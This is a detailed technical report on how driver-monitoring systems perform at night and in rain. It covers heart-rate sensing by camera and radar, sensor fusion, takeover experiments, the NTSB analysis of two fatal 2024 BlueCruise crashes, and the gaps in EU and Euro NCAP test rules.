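In *Near-Infrared Imaging Photoplethysmography During Driving* (2020), Nowara, Marks and colleagues tested both kinds of camera at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories. They lit the face with 940-nanometre lamps and used a filter that blocked nearly all other light. The 18 participants were passengers, because steering would have disturbed the finger sensor that measured their true heart rate. They sat in a parked car and then rode through city traffic, first keeping as still as possible and then talking and looking around as a driver would.

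*Share of the time that the estimate was within six beats per minute of the true heart rate:*

| Condition | Infrared camera | Colour camera, best method |
|---|---|---|
| Parked, sitting still | 81.9% | 91.1% |
| Driving by day, sitting still | 60.0% | 57.3% |
| Driving at night, sitting still | 64.7% | 32.8% |
| Driving by day, moving naturally | 24.5% | 50.6% |
| Driving at night, moving naturally | 16.7% | 29.7% |

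Darkness did not worsen the infrared estimates while people sat still, but natural movement made them unusable both by day and at night. The night results come from only four people, and none of the testing took place in rain.

On the road, even the better heart-rate estimates are too inaccurate for detecting drowsiness. Nowara and colleagues cite an average difference of 7.5 to 10 beats per minute between drowsy and alert people. When participants sat still, the infrared camera's root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, was 11.6 beats per minute on the road. The error was smaller than the drowsy-alert difference only in the parked car, where it was 5.1 beats per minute.

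A colour camera needs enough light on the driver's face, but its automatic exposure can make the face too bright. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimize-at-Capture*, found that this happened when the camera brightened the whole image in response to a dark roof and back seats. Their method takes one short and one long exposure, measures the brightness of the face in each, and calculates the best exposure for a third image. In 48 drivers on real roads, this reduced the average error in heart rate from 14.1 to 7.8 beats per minute.

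Twelve of those drivers drove in overcast or rainy weather. The camera's ordinary automatic exposure gave smaller errors for them than for drivers in bright sun (10.9 against 16.1 beats), so dull daylight is not necessarily a problem. In the one drive in heavy rain at dusk that Wang, Cai and colleagues describe, ordinary automatic exposure gave a better estimate than the new method. The new method needs 45 images a second, which limits each exposure to 22 milliseconds. This was too short, whereas automatic exposure could use exposures three times as long.

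### What radar adds

A cabin radar sends out radio waves and measures how their reflection changes as the driver's chest moves. According to Brandstetter and colleagues, breathing moves the chest by 4 to 12 millimetres and a heartbeat by only 0.2 to 0.6. The movement shifts the phase of the returning wave:

phase shift = 4π × movement / wavelength

At 60 gigahertz the wavelength is five millimetres, so a movement of 0.1 millimetres shifts the phase of the reflected signal by 14.4 degrees, which a radar can measure easily. Separating the heartbeat from everything else that moves is harder. Brandstetter and colleagues mounted a radar in a car's sun visor and recorded data in real traffic. Picking the strongest rhythm in the signal gave the best match for the heart rate in only 44.7% of cases, and rules for choosing among the strongest few raised this to 80.1%.

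*PhysDrive* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared radar with cameras in another 48 drivers on real roads. The best radar method had an average heart rate error of 3.65 beats per minute, compared with 6.29 for a colour camera and 10.69 for an infrared one. The infrared estimates barely followed the true heart rate, with a correlation of 0.12. This fits the MERL results for people who moved naturally, as these drivers did.

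Radar is the only one of the three with an average error well below the difference between drowsy and alert people. *A Comprehensive Review of Unobtrusive Biosensing in Intelligent Vehicles* lists a study of only four people that had a median error of 0.82 beats.

Radar's error rose by about 13% on bumpy roads, and talking and moving also made it less accurate. A driver who leans forward to see through a wet windscreen may therefore weaken the radar signal as well as the camera's view. Light should make no difference to radar, but *PhysDrive* can't confirm that because it doesn't report the radar results separately by lighting. It also groups rainy days with cloudy ones, so it can't show how rain affects radar.

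An accurate heart rate can still be misleading on a wet night. Heart rate tends to fall with drowsiness and rise with stress, so a drowsy driver who is struggling to see could have a normal reading. Breathing rate may help, and radar measures it too. In *On-Road Evaluation of an Unobtrusive In-Vehicle Pressure-Based Driver Respiration Monitoring System*, a pilot study on real roads, Jain and Perez (2025) estimated breathing rate from pressure sensors in the seat, which, like radar, don't depend on light.

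### Combining signals by confidence

*LDIE-FDNet*, a paper on fatigue detection, presents the combination of several signals as an effective answer to interference from light, noise and vibration. That depends on how the software combines them. If two sensors measure the same quantity, the usual method is to give each reading a weight that shrinks with the square of its expected error:

weight = 1 / (expected error)²

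Suppose a radar estimates a heart rate of 62 with an expected error of 4, and a camera estimates 74 with an expected error of 12. The radar's weight is nine times the camera's, and the combined estimate is 63.2. If the camera's software wrongly reports an expected error of 2, the camera gets four times the radar's weight and the estimate becomes 71.6. A driver whose heart has slowed with drowsiness might then look alert. Weighting the sensors this way therefore works only if the software detects when a sensor has become unreliable.

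*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a study of road-facing sensors, recommends reducing the camera's influence when its data become unreliable and treating disagreement with the radar as a warning sign. Disagreement can reveal a problem, but it doesn't show which sensor is faulty.

Software can't simply average eye and heart measurements, because they are different quantities, so it has to learn how each relates to the driver's state. *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* describes a system that combines a cabin camera with heart rate and the skin's electrical conductance to classify the demand on a driver as high or low. Adding the body signals corrected 228 of the 646 cases in which the camera alone had missed high demand. A second program accepts or rejects each result based on the classifier's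 confidence, the quality of the body signals and whether the camera alone gives the same result. If it rejects the result, the system gives no classification and can warn the driver as a precaution.

This reduced the share of high-demand moments wrongly accepted as low-demand from 17.4% to 5.3%. But the system abstained on another 12.7%, so the total share it failed to identify rose slightly, to 18.0%. Abstaining is still safer than giving a confident wrong answer, if the car responds sensibly. Abstaining equally often at random would have left 14.7% wrongly accepted, so the system's abstentions were well targeted.

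Adding sensors can increase false alarms. In one version of the system, missed high-demand moments fell from 658 to 273 out of 3,788, but low-demand moments classified as high rose from 3 to 131 out of 466.

### When one cause disables two sensors

If two signals each failed 5% of the time and their failures were independent, both would fail at once 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time.

Now suppose that rain accounts for 10% of driving and that each signal fails 30% of the time in rain. To average 5% overall, each must fail about 2.2% of the time in dry weather. Even if the failures are independent once the weather is known, the result is very different:

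- In rain: 0.30 × 0.30 = 9%
- In dry weather: 0.022 × 0.022 ≈ 0.05%
- Overall: (0.10 × 9%) + (0.90 × 0.05%) ≈ 0.94%

Both signals fail together nearly four times as often as the first calculation predicted, and about 95% of these joint failures happen in rain. The true rate could be higher, because both signals may fail in a cloudburst and keep working in drizzle.

In this example, adding a third signal with the same weakness would reduce joint failure in rain from 9% to 2.7%. Replacing the second signal with one that fails 5% of the time in any weather would reduce it to 1.5% with only two signals.

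In many real combinations, the sensors share a weakness. Gloves can affect both a touch sensor and an ECG electrode, and an overexposed image spoils both the gaze estimate and the heart rate measured by the camera. *STFTransNet* describes an earlier drowsiness detector that reached 91.2% accuracy by combining lane position, steering and an ECG. On a wet night, the camera may lose the lane markings while gusts disturb the steering, which would leave the ECG as the detector's only dependable signal.

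### Personal baselines and the risk of excusing impairment

The same reading can be normal for one driver and a warning sign for another. In *Steering through Time*, Hakiminejad, Azimi and colleagues (2026) had people wear a wristband for a week and measured how much the interval between heartbeats varied during sleep. Differences between the 37 people with usable data accounted for 82% of the variation in this measure, so each person's own average would be a much better reference than a single figure for everyone. This may not hold for people who are awake and driving, and the study did not adjust for light or weather.

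A system could make that adjustment by storing each driver's usual readings for different conditions and comparing a new reading with the matching set:

adjusted score = (reading − usual reading in these conditions) / usual spread in these conditions

*Illustration only: invented values for weaving within the lane (SDLP), with a warning when the score exceeds 2.*

| | Dry day | Wet night |
|---|---|---|
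| Usual reading when alert | 20 cm | 26 cm |
| Usual spread | 3 cm | 5 cm |
| Warning above | 26 cm | 36 cm |
| Reading when drowsy (7 cm more) | 27 cm: warning | 33 cm: no warning |

Without the adjustment, this driver would get a false alarm on a wet night whenever a reading went slightly above average while they were alert. But the adjustment also makes the system miss the drowsiness, even though the car is weaving more than on the dry day and the road is more dangerous. The system would miss even more drowsiness if the driver was often tired on the wet nights it learned from.

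Software that takes driving conditions as an input may also make little use of its measurements of the driver. In the study of camera and body signals, a classifier given only the driving scenario had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates for high and low demand) of 90.9%, while the system with the camera and body signals reached 91.0%. Combining the scenario with the system's output raised this to 92.4%, so the sensors added a little. A monitor that takes rain and darkness as inputs could similarly get good results by predicting how drivers usually behave in those conditions, and miss a driver who is unusually impaired.

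It is safer to adjust how a driver's state is measured than to change what counts as normal. Wang, Cai and colleagues improved the image by using different exposure limits for overcast and sunny weather, and kept the same definition of a normal heart rate. Nowara and colleagues suggest ignoring periods when the estimate is unreliable, which also leaves the standard for the driver unchanged.

If a system has to allow for different behaviour in rain, designers could keep a second limit that stays the same in all weather. If that limit were 30 centimetres in the example above, the drowsy driver on the wet night would get a warning. An alert driver who weaved that much would get one too, but the message could be that the car is drifting in its lane, not that the driver should take a break.

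## What happens when a driver must take over in darkness or rain?

A driver who takes over at night or in rain may see hazards later and need more room to stop, even when responding as quickly as on a clear day. There is little direct evidence about how much worse these takeovers go. Of the experiments described here, one tested light fog and none tested rain or darkness.

Sometimes the car does not prompt the driver to take over. In two fatal nighttime crashes in the United States in 2024, the automation did not respond to stationary cars, and the driver monitoring systems classified both drivers as attentive for the last five seconds before impact.

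### When the weather ends the automation

A Level 3 system may drive only in the weather, lighting and other conditions its makers designed it for, known as its operational design domain (ODD). When the car is about to leave those conditions, it issues a takeover request. A driver who has been watching a film then has to look up, work out where the other vehicles are and take the wheel.

When California approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot in 2023, it allowed the system to operate only in daylight, at up to 40 miles an hour (64 km/h), and not in heavy rain or heavy fog. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which went on sale in Germany in 2024, could drive in the dark, but only at up to 60 km/h. These were the limits at launch, and later versions may differ.

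Sunset is predictable, so a car that can drive itself only in daylight can ask the driver to take over several minutes early. Rain can start suddenly, and then the driver has to take over just as the road becomes slippery and harder to see. At night, the eyes of a driver who has been looking at a bright screen also need time to adjust to the dark.

Headlights limit how much time that driver has. Suppose they reveal an unlit object 70 metres ahead, and the car is travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second:

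time in view = 70 / 27.8 = 2.5 seconds

A car travelling at 100 km/h needs 77 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, a plausible rate on a wet road. If a stationary object first becomes visible closer than that, the driver would hit it even if they braked the instant it appeared.

An earlier takeover request only partly solves this. If the car's sensors detect the object and the request comes ten seconds before the car would reach it, the object is still 278 metres away. At a constant speed, the driver sees nothing unusual for the first seven and a half seconds. They could use that time to slow down, but only if they know there is a reason to. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* (Peng, Chen and Chen, 2022) recommends telling drivers how urgent the situation is and how to respond, through spoken messages or a windscreen display.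 That advice seems especially useful at night, when the car may detect a hazard well before the driver can.

### Light fog did not slow the first response

Peng and colleagues tested 30 drivers aged 21 to 51 in a simulator. The automated car followed another car along a motorway at 80 km/h while the participant watched videos on a tablet. At the words "Please Takeover", the participant had to press a button and resume driving. At the same moment, the car in front kept its speed, braked moderately or braked hard. Each participant did this 18 times, with visibility of either 140 metres or more than 1,000 metres and a gap of two, three or four seconds to the car in front.

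The researchers measured reaction time, from the request to the button press, and control time, from the button press to the first clear use of a pedal or the steering wheel.

| Average | Clear | Light fog |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 3.10 s | 3.15 s |
| Control time | 4.07 s | 3.71 s |

Neither difference was statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published variation suggests that fog delayed the button press by at most about 0.15 seconds on average.

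The behaviour of the car in front had no effect on reaction time either. Drivers seem to have pressed the button in response to their own car's prompt and assessed the road afterwards. Control time did depend on the car in front, averaging 5.3 seconds when it kept its speed and 2.7 seconds when it braked hard. A long control time is not always a bad sign, because a driver with a clear gap ahead may have no reason to touch the controls.

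Drivers pressed the button quickly, but many of the takeovers were still unsafe. Peng and colleagues classed a takeover as high-risk if the two cars came within 1.5 seconds of colliding at their current speeds. More than half of the 360 takeovers behind a braking car met that definition, and 12 ended in a collision. The odds of a high-risk takeover were about one-fifth as high for drivers who braked first as for those who steered or accelerated first. Each extra second of control time raised the odds by 24%.

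Fog had no significant effect on this risk, probably because it was too thin to hide anything important. Visibility was 140 metres and the gaps between the cars were about 44, 67 and 89 metres, so drivers could still see the car in front and its brake lights, as the researchers point out. They add that earlier studies of fog and takeovers disagree with one another.

Reaction times can miss poor control, because a driver who quickly accelerates towards a braking car still has a good reaction time. Fog may make this error more common. When the car in front braked moderately from three or four seconds ahead, more drivers pressed the accelerator first in fog than in clear weather. Peng and colleagues suggest that the fog made them misjudge the distance. However, the overall effect of fog on the first response in the moderate-braking scenarios was not statistically significant (p = 0.068), so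 the difference may be due to chance.

The results for fog may not apply to darkness or rain. Darkness hides a pedestrian in a black coat but can make tail lights easier to notice, so its effect depends on what the driver has to avoid. Rain adds spray and moving wipers, and it reduces grip. From 80 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared on a dry road stops in 31 metres, but one that brakes at 5 on a wet road needs 49. The extra 18 metres are equivalent to reacting about 0.8 seconds later, but an experiment that measures only reaction time would miss them.

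### Can a driver's eyes predict the takeover?

If camera images could be used to predict that a driver would respond slowly, the car could issue its request to take over earlier. Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, tried to predict reaction time from drivers' eye movements in the five seconds before the request. ("SA" is situation awareness, a person's understanding of what is happening around them and what will happen next.) Drivers in a simulator watched entertainment videos and answered questions, or read news and sent messages, while the car drove itself at 100 km/h. The request came five seconds before a motorway exit, or at a point with no event ahead.

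Researchers combined three eye measurements into a score. The score fell with larger pupils and longer fixations, and rose with longer saccades, the quick eye movements between fixations. People with higher scores tended to press the takeover button sooner. A model that used the score along with age, sex, driving experience, the task and the scenario put reaction times in the right category 82% of the time. The score contributed more to the model's predictions than any other input.

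The 82% accuracy comes from a small test. Wan and colleagues recorded 168 takeovers by 42 people but could use only 108, by 27 people. They kept a fifth of these, about 22, for the final test, so 82% means 18 correct predictions. The next-best model got 16 right. The researchers also caution that a fast response does not guarantee safe control afterwards.

This experiment included no darkness or rain, and both would probably distort the score. Pupil area had the largest weight in the score, at 36%. In the pupil experiment by Salari and colleagues, average pupil area was three times as large with a black screen as with a white one. Drivers in Konstantopoulos's simulator also held their fixations for longer in rain. An alert driver on a wet night could therefore get a low score for reasons that have little to do with awareness. This error would do little harm if the car responded by requesting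 a takeover earlier, but it could matter a lot if the car refused to hand over control.

Gonçalves, Pardo and colleagues (2025), in *It Matters Who Is Behind the Wheel*, tested drivers of a partially automated car in a moving-base simulator in Leeds. For part of the drive, an opaque grey screen covered the road, mirrors and dashboard for three seconds in every nine. The screen simulated glances at a phone, so it is a poor model of bad weather, which usually degrades the view without interrupting it. In other parts, participants did a memory task, with or without the screen. In the urgent takeovers, the car was three or four seconds from a collision when it issued the takeover request.

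The researchers trained a model on 105 takeovers by 33 drivers to predict the time until each driver first braked or steered. Its average error was about 0.28 seconds, but it explained less than half of the variation in these times. The most useful input was whether the driver had advanced training, as police officers and ambulance drivers do. A measure of blink speed, used as a sign of fatigue, was the second most useful. The AttenD distraction algorithm added nothing useful, and the researchers removed it from the model.

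This does not show that looking away is harmless, because the screen hid the road on a fixed schedule, which may have left little variation for AttenD to measure. Each driver also made only about three takeovers, so the combination of training, experience and age may have allowed the model to identify individual drivers. The findings, which Gonçalves and colleagues describe as preliminary, support the modest conclusion that two drivers with similar gaze can differ in how quickly they respond to a hazard.

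Age is one possible reason, though these studies provide little evidence about older drivers in bad weather. The oldest participant in Leeds was 56. Wan and colleagues recruited 13 people over 60 and found that middle-aged drivers responded more slowly than younger and older ones. Older eyes generally let in less light and recover more slowly from glare, so I expect age to matter more at night than it did in these simulators.

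### Ready for which road?

*Driver-Net* (Rezaei and Azarmi, 2025) describes a system that classifies a driver as "ready" or "not ready" to take over. Three cameras film the driver from the front, from the side and over the shoulder. Software extracts head direction, body posture and hand position, and a neural network combines these with the video. The system was up to 95.8% accurate on recordings from the Leeds simulator.

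Driver-Net does not separately measure how demanding the road conditions are, so it could classify a driver with hands on the wheel and eyes ahead the same way on an empty, dry motorway as in a cloudburst. But readiness depends on the road as well as the driver, because a driver is ready if the time they need to understand the situation and act is shorter than the time available. The experiment by Azimi and colleagues suggests that the time available can matter more than the time the driver needs.

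Take a stationary, unlit car in the driver's lane. The time available is the time between seeing it and the last moment at which braking can still prevent a collision:

time available = (distance at which the driver sees the car − braking distance) / speed

*Illustration only: assumes braking at 8 metres per second squared on a dry road and 5 on a wet one.*

| Conditions | Speed | Car visible from | Braking distance | Time available |
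|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 100 km/h | 300 m | 48 m | 9.1 s |
| Wet night | 100 km/h | 70 m | 77 m | None |
| Wet night | 80 km/h | 70 m | 49 m | 0.9 s |
| Wet night | 60 km/h | 70 m | 28 m | 2.5 s |

A driver who needs three seconds to look up and start braking is ready only on the dry day. A driver who is already watching the road and needs only 1.5 seconds is also ready on the wet night at 60 km/h. At 100 km/h on the wet night, no driver is ready, even if a camera confirms that the driver is awake, attentive and holding the wheel.

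The table also suggests that slowing the car before the handover would help. Dropping from 100 to 60 km/h gives the driver two and a half more seconds. To determine when this is necessary, a monitoring system would need the car's speed and at least a rough estimate of visibility and grip, as well as data about the driver.

If the driver is not ready to take over, a Level 3 car can stop in a safe place, which Rezaei and Azarmi call a minimum risk manoeuvre. On a motorway without a hard shoulder, there may be no safe place nearby. A car that stops in its lane at night becomes an obstacle for the drivers behind it, including those who are also relying on automation.

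### Why two cars gave no takeover request

*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines two crashes in which cars hit obstacles of this kind. Both cars were 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, a partial automation system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways but requires them to keep their eyes on the road.

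On 24 February 2024, at 9:48 p.m., one of the Fords hit a stationary Honda in San Antonio, Texas, at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) and killed the Honda's driver. On 3 March, at 3:16 a.m., the other hit a stationary Hyundai in Philadelphia at 72.4 mph (117 km/h). The Hyundai's driver and the driver of a broken-down Toyota in front of it died. In both crashes, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered before the impact.

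A Level 3 system is supposed to detect when the driver must take over, but BlueCruise relies on the driver to do much of this. Above 65 miles an hour (105 km/h), Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and sudden, unnecessary braking is also dangerous.

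Automatic emergency braking was on in both cars, but it requires high confidence that an obstacle is real. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current camera-and-radar systems to reach that confidence when a car approaches a stationary vehicle at high speed at night. In Philadelphia, the combined sensors registered the stationary Hyundai only 0.4 seconds before impact, with the lowest possible confidence. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for a driver to react.

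So the drivers had to notice for themselves that they needed to take over. The driver monitoring system was meant to make sure they were looking, but it failed to do so for a different reason in each crash.

### San Antonio: brief glances that reset the timer

BlueCruise's driver-facing camera started a timer when the driver looked away from the windscreen and issued an alert after five seconds. Even a 0.2-second look back at the windscreen reset the timer.

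The driver in San Antonio was following directions on the centre screen to a charging station. According to NTSB's analysis, he spent four of the last five seconds looking at the screen, in glances of 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each glance he looked at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds respectively. An earlier passage of the same investigation gives his total time looking at the road as no more than 0.4 seconds. The system gave no alert during these five seconds and classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

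The gaze measurements may have been accurate, but the rule discarded the important information in them. The camera saved one picture, two seconds before impact, when the gaze record places the driver's eyes on the screen. It shows a man in glasses with his head turned slightly to the right, one eye apparently closed and the other partly open, which fits a driver looking down at the centre console.

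The system had alerted him twice, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. Each alert came after he had looked away from the road for at least five seconds. The NTSB estimates that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away. The alerts may have made him look back briefly, but they did not keep his eyes on the road.

A stricter three-second limit for long glances, as in Grover and Avery's scheme, would have triggered the last alert at least two seconds earlier, or 67 metres at that speed. The effect of their example rule for repeated glances, ten seconds away from the road within any thirty, is harder to judge. The driver looked away for at least five seconds before the last alert and for four of the final five seconds, at least nine seconds in total. The car's gaze record does not cover the three seconds in between. Depending on what he did then, and on whether an earlier look ahead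 had reset the count, the alert under this rule could have come in good time, just before impact or not at all.

The driver had enough time to avoid the Honda. The road was straight and lit, and he could have seen the car from about 400 metres away, or 12 seconds at his speed. Another driver had changed lanes to avoid it shortly before. But a glance of 0.4 seconds is rarely enough to tell that a car ahead has stopped, especially when the driver does not expect a stopped car. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people watched very short clips of road scenes. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, they missed 57% of the hazards.

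It also cites a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, in which a hazard appeared just after drivers looked back at the road. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took an average of 1.5 seconds to respond and had no collisions. When drivers had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds, the average response time rose to two seconds and collisions were more frequent.

A timer that resets this easily has another weakness, which could matter more on nights with glare and reflections. Suppose a system checks the driver's gaze five times a second and wrongly places 5% of its readings on the road, at random. During a five-second look at a phone it takes 25 readings, and the chance that none of them resets the timer is:

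0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28

About 72% of these long glances would therefore trigger no alert at the five-second mark. Requiring a longer look ahead before the timer resets would prevent this, but it would also make the system more vulnerable to the opposite error described in the first section, in which false readings away from the road stop the timer from resetting. NTSB gives no indication that either kind of measurement error played a part in San Antonio.

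### Philadelphia: a phone in the line of sight

In the second crash, the system recorded the driver's gaze as on the windscreen throughout the last five seconds and classified her as attentive with high confidence. The picture from two seconds before impact shows her facing forward with both eyes open. Her left hand is near the top of the steering wheel, holding a dark, rectangular object of which only the lower edge is visible.

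NTSB's investigators tested whether a phone in that position could make the system misjudge where a driver was looking. In November 2024, at a Ford site in Michigan, they put a volunteer in a stationary Mach-E and matched his position to the driver's as closely as they could. He looked in turn at markers on and below the windscreen and at a phone held upright or sideways on top of the wheel. For each, investigators read off the zone the software assigned to his gaze.

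| Where the volunteer looked | Zone assigned by the software |
|---|---|
| Windscreen, near its lower edge | Windscreen |
| Just below the windscreen | Instruments (once alternating with windscreen) |
| Top of the steering wheel, no phone | Instruments |
| Phone, upright or sideways | Windscreen |

The software was mostly right about the direction of his gaze, but it could not detect that a phone was blocking his view. The camera sits on the steering column and points at the driver's face, so it does not capture the space between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. The test had only one volunteer, who was about eight centimetres taller than the driver. But the problem comes from the camera's position, so it should also occur with other drivers who hold a phone in the same place.

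Measuring gaze direction more precisely would not solve this, because the phone and the road lie in the same direction. A camera mounted elsewhere might see the phone. Software could also compare the directions of the two eyes, which turn inwards to focus on something close. For a phone half a metre away, the directions differ by about seven degrees, compared with almost zero for the road. The system in these cars had a maximum gaze error of 4.1 degrees, so the difference might be hard to measure reliably. It could be even harder at night. Hooge and colleagues found false gaze shifts as pupils widened, and these shifts roughly mirrored each other in the two eyes, so they could look like a change in focus.

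The phone was probably only part of the problem. NTSB estimates that the driver's blood alcohol level was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired, and she also tested positive for cannabis. She was driving through roadworks at 27 miles an hour above the limit. Her speed cut the longest time she could have seen the Hyundai from 7.9 seconds to about five, and a car ahead of her that swerved out of the way may have shortened it further.

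BlueCruise's camera could not have detected the alcohol or sleepiness because Ford designed it to detect only distraction. The car had a separate drowsiness warning, but that relied on variations in steering, so it worked only when the driver was steering. The car was steering itself at 3:15 a.m., so no system was checking whether she was awake or sober enough to take over.

### What NTSB blamed, and what it recommended

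Both crashes happened at night, but NTSB does not blame darkness for either monitoring failure. The timer in San Antonio would have reset just as easily in daylight, and a phone on top of the wheel would still be in the line of sight. The weather was clear and the roads were dry in both cases, and the investigators ruled out weather as a factor. They mention night-time conditions as a limit on the collision warning and emergency braking, which sense what is outside the car.

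Darkness may still have made the hazards harder for the drivers to see. The investigators considered the street lighting in San Antonio adequate, but in Philadelphia, police photographs showed little direct light where the Hyundai had stopped. Even so, the investigators concluded that both drivers had an adequate opportunity to notice the obstacle and start to avoid it.

The NTSB names the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes, due to distraction in San Antonio and to impairment and distraction in Philadelphia. It links the distraction in both cases to overreliance on the automation. It also lists contributing factors, including the automation's inability to detect and respond to the Honda in San Antonio and Ford's poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise in Philadelphia.

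It recommends that the US road-safety regulator require driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation, and that these systems meet three conditions:

- They should warn about short glances that add up over a longer period.
- They should distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in front of it.
- They should time their alerts to keep the driver's eyes off the road as briefly as possible.

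It makes the same three recommendations to Ford for its new cars. It also recommends that Ford keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and limit speeding according to the system's capabilities, the traffic and the complexity of the road. A further recommendation would require cars to record alerts and system faults. In San Antonio, the module that should have saved images of the road and data on obstacle detection recorded nothing about the crash.

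These changes would address the failures in both crashes, but they would not make a monitoring system compare the driver's state with road conditions. BlueCruise used the same five-second limit in a narrow, badly lit roadworks zone as anywhere else, and NTSB notes that it did not lower its alert thresholds there. The investigators say safe partial automation should adapt to traffic, road complexity and weather, but their recommendations on driver monitoring do not include a shorter limit for rain or darkness. A system could meet all three conditions and still allow a glance of the same length at 120 km/h on a wet, unlit motorway as on a dry one at midday.

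## What do current rules and tests require?

European law requires drowsiness and distraction warnings to work at night, but neither EU law nor Euro NCAP, the consumer rating programme, requires tests in rain. Testing in darkness is also limited. The EU's drowsiness rule requires only one correct warning at night, and its distraction rule lets testers choose between day and night if daylight does not affect the system. Euro NCAP's spot checks can all take place by day.

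A national authority has to approve a new model before the manufacturer can sell it in the EU. A technical service, a testing organisation that works for the authority, checks the manufacturer's evidence and runs some tests of its own. Euro NCAP's ratings are separate from this process, and a car can go on sale without one.

Two European Commission regulations apply to driver monitoring. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) covers driver drowsiness and attention warning (DDAW) systems, which mostly rely on steering or lane position. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) covers advanced driver distraction warning (ADDW) systems, which track the driver's gaze. Norman (2026) reports in *EU mandates driver distraction warning tech in cars* that the July 2026 deadline for distraction warnings covered new lorries and buses as well as cars.

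| Rule | Condition | Duty | Test | Manufacturer's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDAW | Night | Work effectively | At least one correct warning at night, unless light does not affect the system | Results from at least ten people, day and night combined |
| DDAW | Rain | None where rain limits the system | None required | Known weather limits and how the system behaves in them |
| ADDW | Night | Work effectively | Spot check by day and night, or only one if daylight does not affect the system | Repeated tests with drivers |
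| ADDW | Rain | No separate duty | None required | Known limits, and proof that the system works in weather that does not limit it |
| Euro NCAP | Night | Work down to 1 lux | Spot checks, with no requirement for darkness | Suggested test cases below 1 lux and at least 30 hours of night driving |
| Euro NCAP | Rain | None | Spot checks only when no rain is falling | No rain category |

### The drowsiness warning and its exception for weather

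The DDAW rule applies to vehicles that can exceed 70 km/h. The system must warn drivers when they reach level 8 on the nine-level Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which means "sleepy, some effort to keep awake". It may also warn them at level 7.

By law, the system must work effectively by day and at night, but only when the weather doesn't limit its operation. The rule doesn't set a minimum amount of rain that a system must tolerate, so one that stopped working in drizzle could comply, as long as the manufacturer documented the limit and explained how the system would behave.

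A second exception matters on wet nights. The rule requires the system to work, at minimum, on a multi-lane divided road with visible lane markings on both sides. It doesn't specify whether the markings must be visible to the driver or to the camera, and a film of water can hide them from both.

A blocked sensor must trigger a failure warning, but the rule exempts temporary blockages such as sun glare, so the driver may not find out that the monitoring has stopped. A manufacturer could argue that spray from a lorry is also temporary.

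The manufacturer tests the system on at least ten people, in a simulator or on a road with a safety backup. Participants rate their sleepiness about every five minutes once they start to feel sleepy. A warning counts as correct if the rating just before or after it is 7 or higher. The system passes if its average sensitivity, the share of drowsy episodes it detects, is above 40% in a simulator or 35% on an open road. An alternative pass mark is based on how much the results vary between people.

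The tests must include both day and night driving, but each person needs to drive in only one of them, and the pass mark applies to the combined results. Suppose five people drive by day and five at night in a simulator, and each becomes drowsy once. If the system warns four of the daytime drivers and one of the night-time drivers, it passes with an average sensitivity of 50%, even though it missed four of the five drowsy drivers at night.

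The pass mark also does not count false alarms. A system that warned every driver every few minutes would have perfect sensitivity. The rule includes a general duty to minimise errors in real driving but sets no numerical limit, so a system that gave many false alarms on dark roads could still pass.

Systems unaffected by light don't need a correct warning at night. This makes sense for the sensors themselves, since a steering-angle sensor works equally well in darkness, but it doesn't account for changes in driver behaviour. If alert drivers steer differently on a dark road, a system that relies on steering can be wrong at night even though its sensor is accurate.

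Manufacturers may replace the sleepiness ratings with another measure, such as PERCLOS, if they show that it is equivalent. At night, this could make the reference itself inaccurate, because a camera that mistakes squinting for closed eyes would overcount drowsy episodes.

The technical service then runs at least one test that the manufacturer proposed. If the system gives no warning, the service may repeat the test up to two times. The rule does not require the service to run this test at night.

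### How long can a driver look away?

The distraction rule sets maximum times for a single long look at a part of the cabin called Area 3. The *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) define this as anything more than 30 degrees below the driver's eye level. It excludes the windows, a 10-degree margin around them, and anything more than 55 degrees to either side. Manufacturers can extend the area.

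The system must warn the driver within 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or above, and within 6 seconds from 20 km/h to just under 50 km/h. Each time limit can rise by 1.5 seconds in a "non-nominal situation", when something about the driver, the vehicle or the environment affects the system but stays within a range the manufacturer has declared. Darkness or reflections from wet glass could qualify if they interfere with the camera.

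*Distance travelled before the latest permitted warning, calculated from these limits:*

| Speed | Normal limit | Distance | Extended limit | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km/h | 3.5 s | 97 m | 5 s | 139 m |
| 50 km/h | 3.5 s | 49 m | 5 s | 69 m |
| 45 km/h | 6 s | 75 m | 7.5 s | 94 m |

The extension gives the software more time to recognise a distracted driver when the image is poor. This is a reasonable response to the sensor effect, but it does not account for the demand effect. At 100 km/h, the car travels another 42 metres in the added time.

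Because the rule changes at 50 km/h, a driver who slows from 50 to 45 km/h in heavy rain can look down for 2.5 seconds longer and travel 26 metres further before the system has to warn them.

Manufacturers can set stricter limits. The rule explicitly lets them adapt warnings to the weather and the road, but does not require it. A car could warn its driver sooner on wet nights, but one that used the same limit in all conditions would also comply.

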